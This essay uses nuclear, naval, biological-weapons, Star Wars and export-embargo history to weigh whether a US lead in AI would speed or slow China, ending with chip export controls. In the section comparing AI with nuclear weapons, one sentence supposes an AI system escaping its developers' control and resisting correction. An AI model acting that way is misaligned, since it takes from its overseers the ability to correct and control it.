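The Soviet Union had started work on a hydrogen bomb before Truman announced the American programme, though it was not ahead. Soviet officials were interested in a "superbomb" by October 1945, when the secret police chief Lavrenti Beria sent a physicist to question Niels Bohr about it (*Physics Today*). *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design*, published by the American Institute of Physics, describes how the physicist Igor Tamm formed a group to study the idea in June 1948, which included the young Andrei Sakharov. In February 1950, within a month of Truman's announcement, the Soviet government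 set 1954 as the target for a finished bomb, so the announcement probably sped up the existing Soviet programme.

The United States tested its first hydrogen device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested one in August 1953. Many people concluded from this that Truman had acted just in time. *Sakharov's H-bomb* (1990), an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, disputes this. The 1953 device was a large fission bomb boosted by some fusion, and the Soviets did not test a design comparable to the American one until three years after the American test.

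Sakharov, who became the main designer of the Soviet bomb and later a dissident, dismissed the idea that Fermi and Rabi's pledge could have worked. In his memoirs he wrote that Soviet leaders would have taken any American renunciation for a clever trick or stupidity, and would have pressed ahead either way. He is a very good witness to the Soviet programme and had no wish to flatter the government. But in 1949 he was 28 and worked in a laboratory, so he was judging Stalin from a distance. His judgement also doesn't refute the whole proposal, because Fermi and Rabi relied much less on Soviet goodwill than on the detection of tests and America's atomic bombs.

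The physicist Herbert York, who had directed one of America's two nuclear weapons laboratories, concluded in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the committee had been basically right. A rough calculation supports him. The Americans took 33 months to go from Truman's decision to their first test. If they had waited until the Soviet test of August 1953 and then taken just as long, they would have had a hydrogen bomb in about May 1956, six months after the comparable Soviet test. In the meantime they would have had well over a thousand atomic bombs. A six-month Soviet lead would have been frightening but probably not decisive. The Soviets probably would not have matched American restraint, as Amodei would expect, but trying it might well have been safe.

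### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a warhead to America. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American intelligence at first estimated how many intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) the Soviets could build, and only gradually began to estimate how many they meant to build. The columnist Joseph Alsop, who said he had invented the phrase "missile gap", reported in 1959 that the Soviets might have 1,500 ICBMs by 1963, compared with America's 130.

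The agencies disagreed widely, as the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) show. These were their forecasts from 1960 for Soviet ICBMs on launchers:

| Forecaster | Mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |
| CIA | 150 | 400 |
| Air Force | 200 | 700 |

The usual figure today for the actual number of Soviet missiles at the time is four, which Military Wiki, a volunteer-written encyclopedia, also gives. By September 1961 the Air Force's intelligence chief had lowered his estimate to about 50. He based this partly on the Soviet Union's aggressive foreign policy, which he argued in a dissent to *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* indicated a substantial missile force.

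The Soviet ICBM force was small because the first missile was too cumbersome to deploy widely. According to a later American estimate in the Office of the Historian's collection, Soviet leaders chose in about 1958 to build only a few and wait for a better design. The Soviets also had shorter-range missiles aimed at Europe. In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?*, the strategist Albert Wohlstetter (1974) pointed out that the Americans had underestimated these by roughly as much as they had overestimated the ICBMs.

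The forecasts were only one cause of the scare. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) says that the agency's estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it. This conclusion is fair, although it favors the CIA. John F. Kennedy had campaigned on the gap since 1958, and his warnings helped him win the presidency in 1960.

Satellite photographs disproved the missile gap in 1961, but the Kennedy administration still built 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 41 submarines carrying Polaris missiles. Eisenhower had begun both programmes, so the United States would have had a large force anyway, though it would probably have been smaller and come later. The number of Minutemen was partly a compromise with the Air Force, which had wanted at least twice as many.

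Khrushchev had tried to look strong without spending much, and he ended up facing an American build-up he couldn't match. In 1962 he tried to narrow the gap quickly by putting shorter-range missiles in Cuba. When Kennedy forced him to remove them, a Soviet diplomat told his American counterpart that the United States would never be able to do that again. The Soviet Union had about 200 ICBMs in 1964 and 1965, 570 by mid-1967, and more than the United States by the end of the decade.

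The Soviet Union would probably have built many of these missiles even without the American build-up or the humiliation in Cuba, because it had been working on the better design since about 1958. Leonid Brezhnev, who replaced Khrushchev in 1964, was also more willing to give the armed forces what they asked for. But Soviet leaders had just faced a crisis from a weaker position, and that experience very likely affected how many missiles they ordered.

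### Missile defence and multiple warheads

In the early 1960s American officials expected the Soviets to build a huge anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system to shoot down incoming warheads. Paul Nitze, a former deputy defence secretary, recalled one forecast in a comment on Wohlstetter's second article, *Rivals, but No "Race"*. The forecast was for 2,000 long-range interceptors and 6,000 to 8,000 short-range ones. By 1974 the Soviets had fewer than 100 long-range interceptors and no short-range ones.

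The United States responded with MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles), which let each missile carry several warheads aimed at separate targets, so that there would be too many to shoot down. In 1967 Defence Secretary Robert McNamara told Congress that the United States had to plan as if some Soviet defence would protect major cities by the early 1970s. Within a year, almost all American analysts agreed that one of the two suspected systems could not stop missiles, and the Soviets never extended the other beyond Moscow. The United States began deploying MIRVs in 1970 anyway. They were also a cheap way to hit more targets, and the armed forces would probably have wanted them for that reason alone.

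Nitze thought that the Soviets had given up on short-range interceptors because American MIRVs would have overwhelmed them. If so, the American build-up made the Soviets abandon a programme, as advocates of a lead would hope. But America's lead in MIRVs lasted only about five years and resulted in its own land-based missiles becoming more vulnerable, because the Soviets were testing MIRVs by 1974 and could threaten those missiles within a few years.

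The two sides handled missile defence better. McNamara opposed a full defence of American cities because the Soviets could cancel it out by building more missiles. Soviet leaders at first saw nothing wrong with defences. In July 1967 Sakharov secretly urged them to accept an American proposal that both countries give up missile defences, but they ignored him. Five years later the two countries signed the ABM Treaty, which limited each to two sites with 100 interceptors apiece. Here, expecting a reaction helped to prevent a race, because both governments could see that a defence would provoke more missiles and leave neither safer.

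A second 1972 agreement froze the number of missile launchers for five years but put no limit on MIRVs. Both sides kept adding warheads to a fixed number of missiles.

### Was each side reacting to the other?

Many critics of American policy thought that the United States overestimated Soviet forces, built enough weapons to beat the worst case, and so pushed the Soviets to build more. One essay in The New York Review of Books argued that twenty years of warnings about the Soviet threat had been consistently exaggerated and had fed this spiral.

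To test the claim about overestimates, Wohlstetter collected 51 forecasts of Soviet missiles and bombers from the annual statements that American defence secretaries sent to Congress between 1962 and 1971. He then compared the midpoint of each forecast range with what the Soviets had deployed by the forecast's target date.

| Weapon | Forecasts that were too high | Average forecast as a share of the real number |
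|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | 0 of 11 | 67% |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 1 of 15 | 74% |
| Heavy bombers | 1 of 14 | 91% |
| Medium bombers | 0 of 11 | 77% |

The errors were larger than the table suggests, because the forecasters already knew about many of the missiles they were counting. Wohlstetter estimated that the Soviets added, on average, three times as many ICBMs as the Americans had forecast. He also denied that the United States was racing. Its strategic budget, in 1974 dollars, fell from more than $19 billion in the peak years around 1960 to less than $7 billion in 1974. He added that even an overestimate need not cause a build-up, because a large enough threat can make a response look futile, as McNamara had concluded about defending cities.

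Morton Halperin and Jeremy Stone, two advocates of arms control, replied that Wohlstetter had counted missiles and bombers but left out the forecasts of Soviet missile defences and MIRVs. Those forecasts had been too high, and officials had used them to justify American MIRVs and missile defences. Officials could also release secret figures selectively, making the threat look larger to the public than it did in the full estimates. Halperin and Stone thought Americans were generally slow to believe the Soviets could make a breakthrough, then too quick to assume they would mass-produce it, and then surprised by how long production continued. That pattern fits the early Soviet bomb, the missile gap and the build-up of the 1960s, and it explains how both sides of the argument could find so many examples.

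Wohlstetter's choice of dates also matters. His forecasts begin in 1962, just after the worst overestimate, and his budget figures begin near a peak. Missiles take years to design and build, so the Soviet build-up of 1964 to 1972 could have been a delayed response to the American one before it. That delay could explain why Soviet forces grew while American budgets shrank, a pattern that does not look like a simple spiral. Wohlstetter himself accepted that the two sides' programs interacted, though he called the interactions "muffled, lagged and very complex".

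Others thought the real competition was domestic. Congressman Les Aspin said in 1974 that the Army was competing with the Navy, and that the Soviet Union was never the Pentagon's competitor. Alsop thought similar rivalry among the Soviet services had held back Khrushchev's missiles. Wohlstetter replied that such rivalries need not increase spending, because other officials are competing to cut it. Domestic politics seems to explain the size and timing of many programmes well, but it does not explain why Stalin ordered a crash effort two weeks after Hiroshima.

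The National Institute for Public Policy's *The “Action-Reaction” Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities*, which defends the modernisation of American nuclear forces, concludes that the record since the late 1960s disproves both claims of the action-reaction theory, that American building causes Soviet building and that American restraint brings Soviet restraint. The evidence against the second claim is much stronger. Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, told Congress in 1979 that the Soviets built both when the Americans built and when the Americans cut.

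In Richardson's equations, a rival reacts just as strongly to a cut as to an increase. The Soviet Union seems to have reacted more strongly to American increases than to American cuts. If China behaves the same way, Tegmark could be right that an American push speeds China up, and Amodei could also be right that an American halt would not stop China.

### Did arms control come from superiority or from parity?

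The entente strategy assumes that a weaker rival will eventually accept terms from a much stronger one. Some of the nuclear record supports this. In 1963, when the United States had several times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union, the two countries and Britain signed a treaty to stop testing in the atmosphere. Sakharov, who had worked for the treaty, explains in the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience* that he considered it historic. But it allowed underground tests, so both superpowers could keep improving their weapons, and it did not limit how many they built.

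The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree to limit the size of their nuclear forces until they were close to parity. In January 1964 President Johnson proposed a verified freeze on strategic missiles and bombers. The Soviets refused because it would have kept them in second place. They accepted a freeze on missile launchers in 1972, after they had caught up. Cameron, a historian of arms control, notes that the 1972 agreements fit the economist Thomas Schelling's view that the purpose of arms control was to stabilize the balance between the superpowers.

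Parity was only part of the explanation. The United States was still ahead in MIRVs and missile defence technology, and President Nixon believed that his ABM programme had given the Soviets a reason to negotiate. In the 1980s NATO deployed new missiles in Europe to offset a Soviet advantage there, and the 1987 treaty then abolished that whole class of missile. The Soviets destroyed more than twice as many as the Americans. In both cases, a programme that the Soviets wanted to stop helped in negotiations. But neither case required overall superiority, and in Europe NATO had been catching up.

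In July 1991, five months before it dissolved, the Soviet Union signed a treaty with the United States that limited each side to 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads. The West did win a political victory that year, the one Amodei refers to in the phrase "eternal 1991", but the year's main arms treaty treated the two sides as equals on paper.

Advocates can reply that the Soviet Union refused an agreement in 1964 because it expected to catch up, and was right. A China that could never get enough advanced chips might not have that hope, and so might settle sooner. This is plausible, but the nuclear arms race doesn't test it, because the Americans failed to keep uranium from the Soviets for long. The nuclear record also suggests that a country that is behind but still hopes to catch up will put off signing until it does, so a large but temporary lead, which is all Amodei asks for, could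 delay an agreement.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Governments ordered and paid for every nuclear weapon, so a president could stop a programme by refusing to fund it. Private companies build frontier AI, mostly with investors' money, so a treaty with Beijing would work only if both governments could make their companies comply.

AI also makes money, so a company that earns more with each better model has much less reason to stop than a government buying missiles. The General Advisory Committee noted that the hydrogen bomb had "no known or foreseen nonmilitary applications", so nobody would have lost profits by giving it up. The cost of missiles also helped to restrain the nuclear competition. One 1958 study described a hypothetical contest in which the West might need half a million missiles, and Wohlstetter observed that these would have cost more than America's national income,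 so the government would have stopped long before buying that many.

Arms control depended on each side seeing what the other had. Fermi and Rabi were counting on tests being detectable. Satellites ended the false belief in a missile gap and later let each government check compliance with the 1972 agreements by counting missile silos. Training an AI model produces no explosion to detect. In one respect AI is easier to study, because American evaluators can test many Chinese models themselves, whereas the United States could not test Soviet missiles. But a similar false belief about AI would most likely concern models that developers had not released.

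The most important difference is that a nuclear weapon does nothing until someone uses it. The United States could hold a nuclear lead fairly safely by leaving its bombs in storage, but a company with a lead in AI runs its best models every day and increasingly uses them to build the next ones. Nuclear weapons sometimes surprised their designers. An American hydrogen bomb test in 1954 was about two and a half times as powerful as predicted, and its fallout poisoned the crew of a Japanese fishing boat and people in the Marshall Islands. But the explosion was over in moments, and the designers could correct their mistake before the next test. An AI system that had escaped its developers' control might keep acting and resist correction.

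## What do other arms races and technology embargoes show?

The nuclear arms race is a single case, and the weapons were so destructive that both governments had unusual reasons for caution. Other contests went differently. Britain kept its naval lead over Germany before 1914, but the two countries still went to war. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, while the Soviet Union secretly built more of them. In the 1980s Moscow soon gave up trying to match Ronald Reagan's missile defence programme. For more than 40 years the West refused to sell its best technology to the Soviet bloc, and that embargo is the closest precedent for today's chip controls.

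### The Anglo-German naval race

In 1898 Germany had a very strong army but a modest navy. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the naval ministry, got parliament to pass a law that year for 19 battleships and another in 1900 that doubled the number to 38. Although he did not expect to defeat the Royal Navy, he wanted a fleet strong enough that Britain would lose too many ships in a battle to defend itself afterward against France and Russia. He thought Britain would therefore avoid a fight and make concessions.

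Tirpitz knew that his plan had a "danger zone", the years in which the British could see the German fleet growing and could still sink it with few losses. Admiral John Fisher, the head of the Royal Navy, suggested a surprise attack to King Edward VII, who told him he must be mad. Building more ships than Germany was safer, and Britain was rich enough to do it. Britain also settled its colonial quarrels with France in 1904 and Russia in 1907, which ruined Tirpitz's calculation because it depended on Britain having other enemies.

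In 1906 the British completed HMS *Dreadnought*. It had ten 12-inch guns when most battleships had four of that size, and it was faster than any of them. It made older battleships much less valuable, and Britain owned far more of those than anyone else. Critics complained that Admiral Fisher, the head of the navy, had thrown away Britain's lead and let Germany start again almost level. He could answer that Japan and the United States were already working on similar ships, so it was better to be first. In the short run the new ship slowed Germany, whose yards started no battleships for nearly two years while designers worked out a response. The German government also had to pay for larger ships and for widening the Kiel Canal so they could pass through.

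Britain's new Liberal government then cut the planned building rate from four large warships a year to three, and then to two in 1908. It wanted to save money and hoped for an arms agreement at the 1907 peace conference in The Hague. Germany refused to discuss limits there and raised its own rate to four ships a year in 1908. This is good evidence that Germany would not have stopped if Britain had. It is weaker evidence about how Germany would have responded to a real concession, because Britain was still well ahead and intended to stay there.

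Early in 1909 the British Admiralty warned that Germany could have 17 dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912. Its officials knew that Germany had placed some orders ahead of schedule and that the arms maker Krupp had expanded its factories. The cabinet was arguing over whether to build four ships or six. Newspapers and the opposition took up the slogan "We want eight, and we won't wait", and the government agreed to eight. By the spring of 1912 Germany had nine dreadnoughts, not 17. Officials had estimated how many ships Germany could build, but the public took the estimate as a forecast, as also happened with the missile gap 50 years later.

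Britain won the naval race. When war began in August 1914, it had about 30 dreadnought battleships and battlecruisers, and Germany had fewer than 20. The British government could raise income tax to pay for its ships, while the German government struggled to get new taxes through parliament and also had to fund its army, which took priority from 1912. Germany eventually gave up trying to catch a determined leader, as advocates of the entente strategy would hope a rival would.

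Winning the naval race did not bring Britain a settlement with Germany. In February 1912 the British war minister, Richard Haldane, went to Berlin to look for one. The Germans wanted Britain to promise neutrality in a European war before they would slow their shipbuilding, and Britain refused. Germany later turned down a British proposal for a "naval holiday", a year in which neither side would start a new battleship. By then Britain was cooperating closely with France, which had moved its main fleet to the Mediterranean and was relying on the Royal Navy to protect its northern coast.

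The First World War began with a crisis in the Balkans, and Britain entered it when Germany invaded Belgium, so battleships were at most an indirect cause. History News Network's *Do Arms Races Cause Wars?* contrasts two popular lessons. Edward Grey, Britain's foreign secretary in 1914, thought the arms race had made war inevitable. The Second World War seemed to prove him wrong, since Britain, France and the United States had failed to outgun Hitler. Tirpitz built the German fleet to gain bargaining power, but it helped to create the coalition that Germany fought. Without the fleet, Britain would probably still have opposed German domination of Europe, though it might have been less committed to France.

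### Giving up biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stocks, whatever other countries did. His advisers thought the weapons slow and unpredictable, and the country already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The advisers also worried that American research was showing poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. In 1972 the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and many other states signed a convention that banned developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons but provided no inspectors.

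The Soviet Union greatly expanded its existing biological weapons programme. In about 1973 it set up Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian drug and vaccine organisation. The whole programme came to employ tens of thousands of people, who worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox and tried to make bacteria resistant to antibiotics. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. Western governments had little idea of the programme's size until Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992.

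Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon. American intelligence may have encouraged their disbelief. In the late 1960s the FBI and the US Army used a double agent to pass the Soviets false information about a new nerve gas, partly hoping they would waste money trying to copy it. Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former American diplomat, argued in 2000 that a similar operation had led Moscow to think a secret American germ weapons programme was continuing. If he is right, part of the American government was undermining a promise that the United States was keeping. Nobody has shown that Moscow made any decision because of this false information.

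The Soviets also had domestic reasons for their programme. Leading biologists wanted money for genetics, which Stalin's government had crippled, and they knew the generals would pay for research with military uses. Moscow would therefore probably have kept a large programme even if American intelligence had been honest. Inspections might have made it smaller, or at least easier to discover.

The biological weapons case supports Amodei's claim that authoritarian rivals would keep going if democracies stopped more strongly than any other case in this section. It also shows that a government can sometimes give something up and lose little, even if its rival does not do the same. The Soviet Union had a long lead in biological weapons but gained no obvious power from it, partly because it could not threaten anyone with weapons it denied having. Most other countries kept their word. The United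 States would lose far more by giving up frontier AI than it did when Nixon renounced biological weapons, which his armed forces did not much want.

### Star Wars

President Reagan announced in March 1983 that the United States would look for ways to shoot down nuclear missiles in flight. The programme was officially the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), but most people called it Star Wars. Some of its admirers think it helped end the Cold War by confronting Moscow with a technological contest it could not afford. The nuclear analyst Pavel Podvig checked that claim in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, using the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party's secretary for the defence industry from 1974 to 1990.

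Soviet leaders condemned Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative at once but did little about it for two years. The commission that oversaw the defence industry planned about 20 meetings for the third quarter of 1983, and none was related to Reagan's announcement. An expert group led by the physicist Evgeny Velikhov concluded that even prototypes of laser and other beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000. The weapons designers were more enthusiastic, because an American programme helped them argue for funding their own.

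In July 1985 the Soviet government approved two large research packages that the designers had wanted, one on ground-based missile defences and the other on weapons in space. The aim was to have the technology ready by 1995 in case the country needed it, without committing to deploy anything. Most of the projects already existed, and the space package included almost every Soviet rocket and satellite programme of the time, even the Mir space station. Podvig suspects that the industry grouped them with the work against SDI to make their funding more secure. Judging the Soviet reaction to SDI by the package's budget would therefore have greatly exaggerated it. Estimates of how China has responded to American AI policy could go wrong in the same way if Chinese officials relabel existing programmes.

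The Skif laser weapon project shows how quickly the Soviet response faded. It had started in 1976 but still had no suitable laser. In 1985 the government ordered the designers to fly a mockup the following year. By early 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev was trying to negotiate limits on weapons in space, so officials cancelled every experiment on board that looked like a weapons test. The spacecraft launched that May but failed to reach orbit because of a software error. Work on Skif had stopped by September.

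Much cheaper plans replaced these projects. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Gorbachev offered deep cuts in nuclear weapons, then withdrew the offer when Reagan refused to limit SDI. Two days later the Politburo asked for ways to defeat an American missile defence. Engineers proposed missiles that would burn their fuel faster, spin so that a laser could not heat one spot, or split early in flight into as many as ten targets. Most of the ideas used proven technology. The Soviets kept them as contingency plans, and Podvig argues that these plans gave Gorbachev the confidence to drop his objections to SDI and go ahead with arms reductions.

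Podvig found no sign that the Strategic Defense Initiative put measurable strain on the Soviet economy. He thinks it delayed arms control, since Soviet negotiators would not cut their missiles while the United States was free to build defences. The programme also failed to discourage missile development. One Soviet response was a warhead that glides through the atmosphere, which flew twice in 1990. Russia tested it again in 2004 and presented it as a response to a newer American missile defence plan.

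These documents are better evidence of what officials approved than of what frightened Gorbachev. Soviet veterans have said both that they saw through SDI early and that it worried their leaders a great deal. The files show that arguments for moving money from weapons to the civilian economy became prominent only in about 1988, after the main decisions on SDI. Without SDI, most of the Soviet projects would probably have gone ahead, though some with less money.

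The Soviets reacted faster to a smaller American weapon. In August 1983 they announced that they would stop testing anti-satellite weapons. The United States then tested its own, launched from a fighter aircraft, twice in 1984, though not against a satellite. Two weeks after the second test, the Soviet government decided to develop a similar system, which never reached flight tests. Congress partly reciprocated the one-sided Soviet halt after an American missile destroyed a satellite in 1985, barring further tests against targets in space for as long as the Soviets kept to their moratorium.

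The main lesson for AI is that a rival may respond to a lead without trying to match it. China could answer an American military advantage in AI with more nuclear warheads, or with cheap weapons against satellites and data centres. American officials who counted only frontier models might think China had stopped competing.

### The CoCom embargo

In 1949 the United States and its main European allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), and Japan joined in 1952. Its members kept lists of weapons, nuclear equipment and civilian goods with military uses, and agreed not to sell the listed items to communist countries without the other members' consent. CoCom was not based on a treaty, and each government enforced the rules on its own companies.

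The embargo's effect on Soviet computing is hard to measure. In the late 1960s the Soviet government decided to copy IBM's System/360, a family of computers that IBM had announced in 1964, and the first copies appeared in the early 1970s. Soviet engineers later copied American minicomputers and Intel's microprocessors. In the 1980s Western estimates often put Soviet computing five to ten years behind, and further for the most powerful machines. Copying saved design work and let the Soviets run existing software. But, as with distillation in AI, copying could not put them ahead, and they still had to learn to manufacture what they copied.

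The Soviet economy would have held computing back even without an embargo. Factory managers earned bonuses for meeting output targets, so they had little reason to stop a production line and install something new. Secrecy kept advances in military laboratories from reaching civilian factories, and chip plants threw away much of what they made. If Western companies had been free to sell, the Soviets would surely have bought better computers, though they might then have built fewer of their own. The embargo probably delayed some kinds of equipment by several further years, but nobody has separated its effect from that of central planning.

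It is also unclear whether the embargo made the Soviet Union try harder. In the early 1960s the Soviets built Zelenograd, a city for microelectronics outside Moscow, with advice from two American engineers who had once spied for them. Being unable to buy advanced chips gave them a reason to make their own, but they were building missiles and would have wanted a chip industry anyway, if only because they could not trust an enemy to supply parts. The embargo's most visible effect on Soviet effort was to direct more of it into copying and theft.

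Soviet theft of Western technology was extensive. In 1981 and 1982 a KGB officer, Vladimir Vetrov, gave French intelligence thousands of documents about the KGB's collection of this technology. In 1983 customs officers in West Germany and Sweden seized parts of a powerful American computer system on its way to the Soviet Union. In the most famous case, a Japanese subsidiary of Toshiba and a Norwegian company, Kongsberg, sold a Leningrad shipyard the machines and controllers to make quieter submarine propellers. When the sale became public in 1987, members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio outside the Capitol. American officials blamed the sale for making Soviet submarines harder to hear, although the submarines had begun getting quieter before the machines arrived.

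The allies quarrelled over the embargo from the start. European governments wanted trade with the East and pressed for shorter lists, and in 1957 Britain abandoned the extra restrictions that applied to China. The worst dispute came in 1982, when Reagan went beyond CoCom's lists and tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline if they used American technology or belonged to American firms. Even Margaret Thatcher, his closest ally, objected. European governments told the companies to honour their contracts, and Reagan lifted the sanctions after five months.

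Controls also hurt the countries that imposed them. A panel of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1987 that American export controls had cost the country $9.3 billion and 188,000 jobs in 1985. Despite these strains, CoCom lasted until 1994, a long time for an informal arrangement. Its members faced a common enemy with a large army in central Europe. The United States also supplied much of their defence, so they had strong reasons to accept American demands.

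### Do arms races lead to war?

Four cases cannot show how often arms races end in war, so political scientists have studied larger sets of disputes. *Arms Races and Escalation* (Wallace, 1979) examined 99 serious disputes between major powers. Wallace smoothed the figures for each country's arms spending, calculated how fast it was growing, and multiplied the two growth rates together. He counted a dispute as following an arms race if the result was high. War followed in 23 of the 28 disputes with an arms race (82%) and in 3 of the 71 without one (4%).

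The result looked very strong, but critics soon found reasons to doubt it. Wallace had split the world wars into many separate disputes between pairs of countries, so most of his evidence came from two wars. He also multiplied the two countries' growth rates in military spending, which can make a one-sided build-up count as a race. Two countries whose spending grows by 10% a year get a score of 100, as do two whose spending grows by 25% and 4%.

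Diehl (1983), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, tried to replicate the finding with major-power disputes from 1816 to 1970, but changed how disputes were coded and how the index identified a mutual build-up. Only 25% of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up became wars, and almost 77% of the wars had no such build-up before them. He found no apparent relationship between arms races and war. The 77% is weak evidence against a link, however, because roughly 85% of the disputes had no build-up before them either. In one version of his test, war followed 23% of disputes with a build-up and 12% of those without, a difference that could easily be chance in a sample of 86.

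Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, tested several measures of an arms race on several sets of disputes. The link with war was positive and statistically significant every time, and it held when she removed the disputed cases from the world wars. In one set of 257 disputes, 14 of the 53 that involved an arms race became wars (26%), compared with 17 of the other 204 (8%). She also found that many of the races Wallace and Diehl had counted as peaceful involved countries that were at war with each other within five years.

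Sample's later study, *The Outcomes of Military Buildups* (2002), added disputes involving smaller states. Build-ups made war more likely between two major powers and between two minor ones, but not between a major power and a minor one. Among major powers, the pattern disappeared after the Second World War. Nuclear weapons are an obvious possible reason, but major powers have fought too few wars with each other since 1945 to test this. The evidence is therefore weakest for pairs like the United States and China today.

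All these studies began with disputes, so their data exclude any arms race that deterred two countries from starting one. *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (Gibler, Rider and Hutchison, 2005) therefore began with pairs of strategic rivals between 1816 and 1993 and identified their arms races independently of any disputes. Races made both disputes and wars more likely, and the paper found no sign of deterrence. It also modelled the start of a dispute separately from its escalation to war, in case hostility between the rivals explained both the race and the war.

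That last possibility is the hardest to rule out. Suppose that 30% of disputes between bitter enemies become wars and 5% of disputes between milder rivals do, whether or not there is an arms race. Suppose also that bitter enemies account for 80% of disputes with a race but only 10% of those without one. War would then follow 25% of disputes with a race and 7.5% of those without, almost the same rates as in Sample's 257 disputes, even though the races in this example cause no wars.

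Causation can also run the other way, because a government that expects a war has good reason to arm for it. Statistical controls help only if researchers can measure hostility and expectations, which is difficult when governments hid their plans. *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate* (Crescenzi and Diehl, 1998), a response to Sample's first study, called for tests of whether the link was direct, indirect or spurious. Glaser's *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?* allows that a race could make war more likely yet still be the right choice for a country facing an aggressor, since the alternative might be defeat.

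*Military Spending and War*, a 2025 working paper by the economists Benmelech and Monteiro, covers 161 countries over 75 years. In contrast, it found that higher military spending did not make conflict more likely in the next few years. A 12% increase in spending was associated with a 2% fall, relative to the average, in the likelihood of conflict ten years later. Benmelech and Monteiro argue that the true effect on peace may be larger, because countries that expect trouble tend to spend more. But the fall came from civil conflicts, which are much more common than wars between states.

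Benmelech and Monteiro found that an 11% rise in two countries' joint military spending was associated with a 5.3% fall in the likelihood of conflict between them ten years later. That result includes indirect conflict, such as supporting the other country's enemies, and rests on only 61 conflicts. For direct fighting alone, the association was not statistically significant. The link also seems to depend on who is arming. In the long run, more spending was associated with less conflict among democracies and slightly more among autocracies. That fits Amodei's view that it matters who has the weapons, though the difference might also reflect which countries are in dangerous regions.

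Together these studies make it likely that an arms race is a warning sign, which was Wallace's minimum claim in 1979. They provide much less evidence on whether one side's bid for a lead makes the other speed up, since it is hard to distinguish a reaction from a coincidence using either his index or Richardson's model.

### The four cases side by side

Historians know the order of events in these cases much better than they know why the rival acted. The last column separates the two.

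| Case | Who moved first | Did the rival accelerate? | Was restraint matched? | How confident are historians? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval race | Germany, with its 1898 law | Yes, Britain built more and won | No, Germany sped up after British cuts | High on the race itself, divided on its part in causing the war |
| Biological weapons | The US, by renouncing them in 1969 | Yes, in secret | Not by the Soviet Union, but by most countries | High on the Soviet expansion, low on the effect of American deception |
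| Strategic Defense Initiative | The US, in 1983 | Briefly, and mostly through existing projects | Partly, on anti-satellite tests | Fairly high on Soviet programmes, divided on the end of the Cold War |
| CoCom | The US and its allies, in 1949 | More copying and theft, but no clear rise in total effort | Little evidence, since the West never lifted the embargo during the Cold War | High on the Soviet lag, low on how much the embargo caused |

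## Have chip export controls slowed China's AI effort or spurred it?

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, two years before Amodei's essay, so this part of the entente strategy has a record to examine. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the branch of the Commerce Department that licenses sensitive exports, says its rules restrict China's ability both to buy advanced chips and to manufacture them. The policy needs both restrictions because a ban on sales alone would give Chinese chipmakers a home market with no foreign competitors. Restricting their access to chipmaking machines is meant to keep them from supplying that market.

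Export controls may slow China's AI laboratories while spurring its chipmakers, and much of the disagreement about whether the controls work comes from people looking at only one of these groups.

### How the controls work

A company needs a licence to send a controlled item to China. Officials may review applications case by case or with a presumption of denial, which means they refuse nearly all of them.

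Two numbers largely determine whether an AI chip needs a licence. Total processing performance (TPP) is how many trillion operations a chip can do each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 does about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Under the October 2023 rules, a data-centre chip falls in the most restricted class if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92. The density test stops manufacturers from avoiding the limit by selling several small chips in place of a large one.

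The rules on chipmaking apply to factories as well as machines. Converge Digest's *Summary of new U.S. multilateral controls on advanced semiconductors* (2022) lists the Chinese factories originally covered: those making processors of the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or newer, working memory at 18 nanometres or less, or storage chips with at least 128 layers. Americans also needed a licence to help such a factory. The Dutch government had already kept ASML from selling China its best machines, which print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Chinese factories use older machines and expose some layers several times, which is slower and spoils more chips.

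An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of chips beside it that supply data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. The bureau restricted this memory in December 2024. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, the aim was to delay China's development of advanced AI and weaken its domestic chip industry.

### Four years of changing rules

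| Date | American policy |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for the most powerful AI chips and for supplies to advanced Chinese chip factories |
| October 2023 | Wider limits on chips and equipment, and on sales through third countries |
| December 2024 | Limits on high-bandwidth memory, and over 140 additions to the trade blacklist |
| April 2025 | Licence requirement for Nvidia's H20, which halted sales |
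| July and August 2025 | H20 sales allowed again, with 15% of the revenue going to the US government |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the more powerful H200 |
| November 2026 | Licences for overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies |

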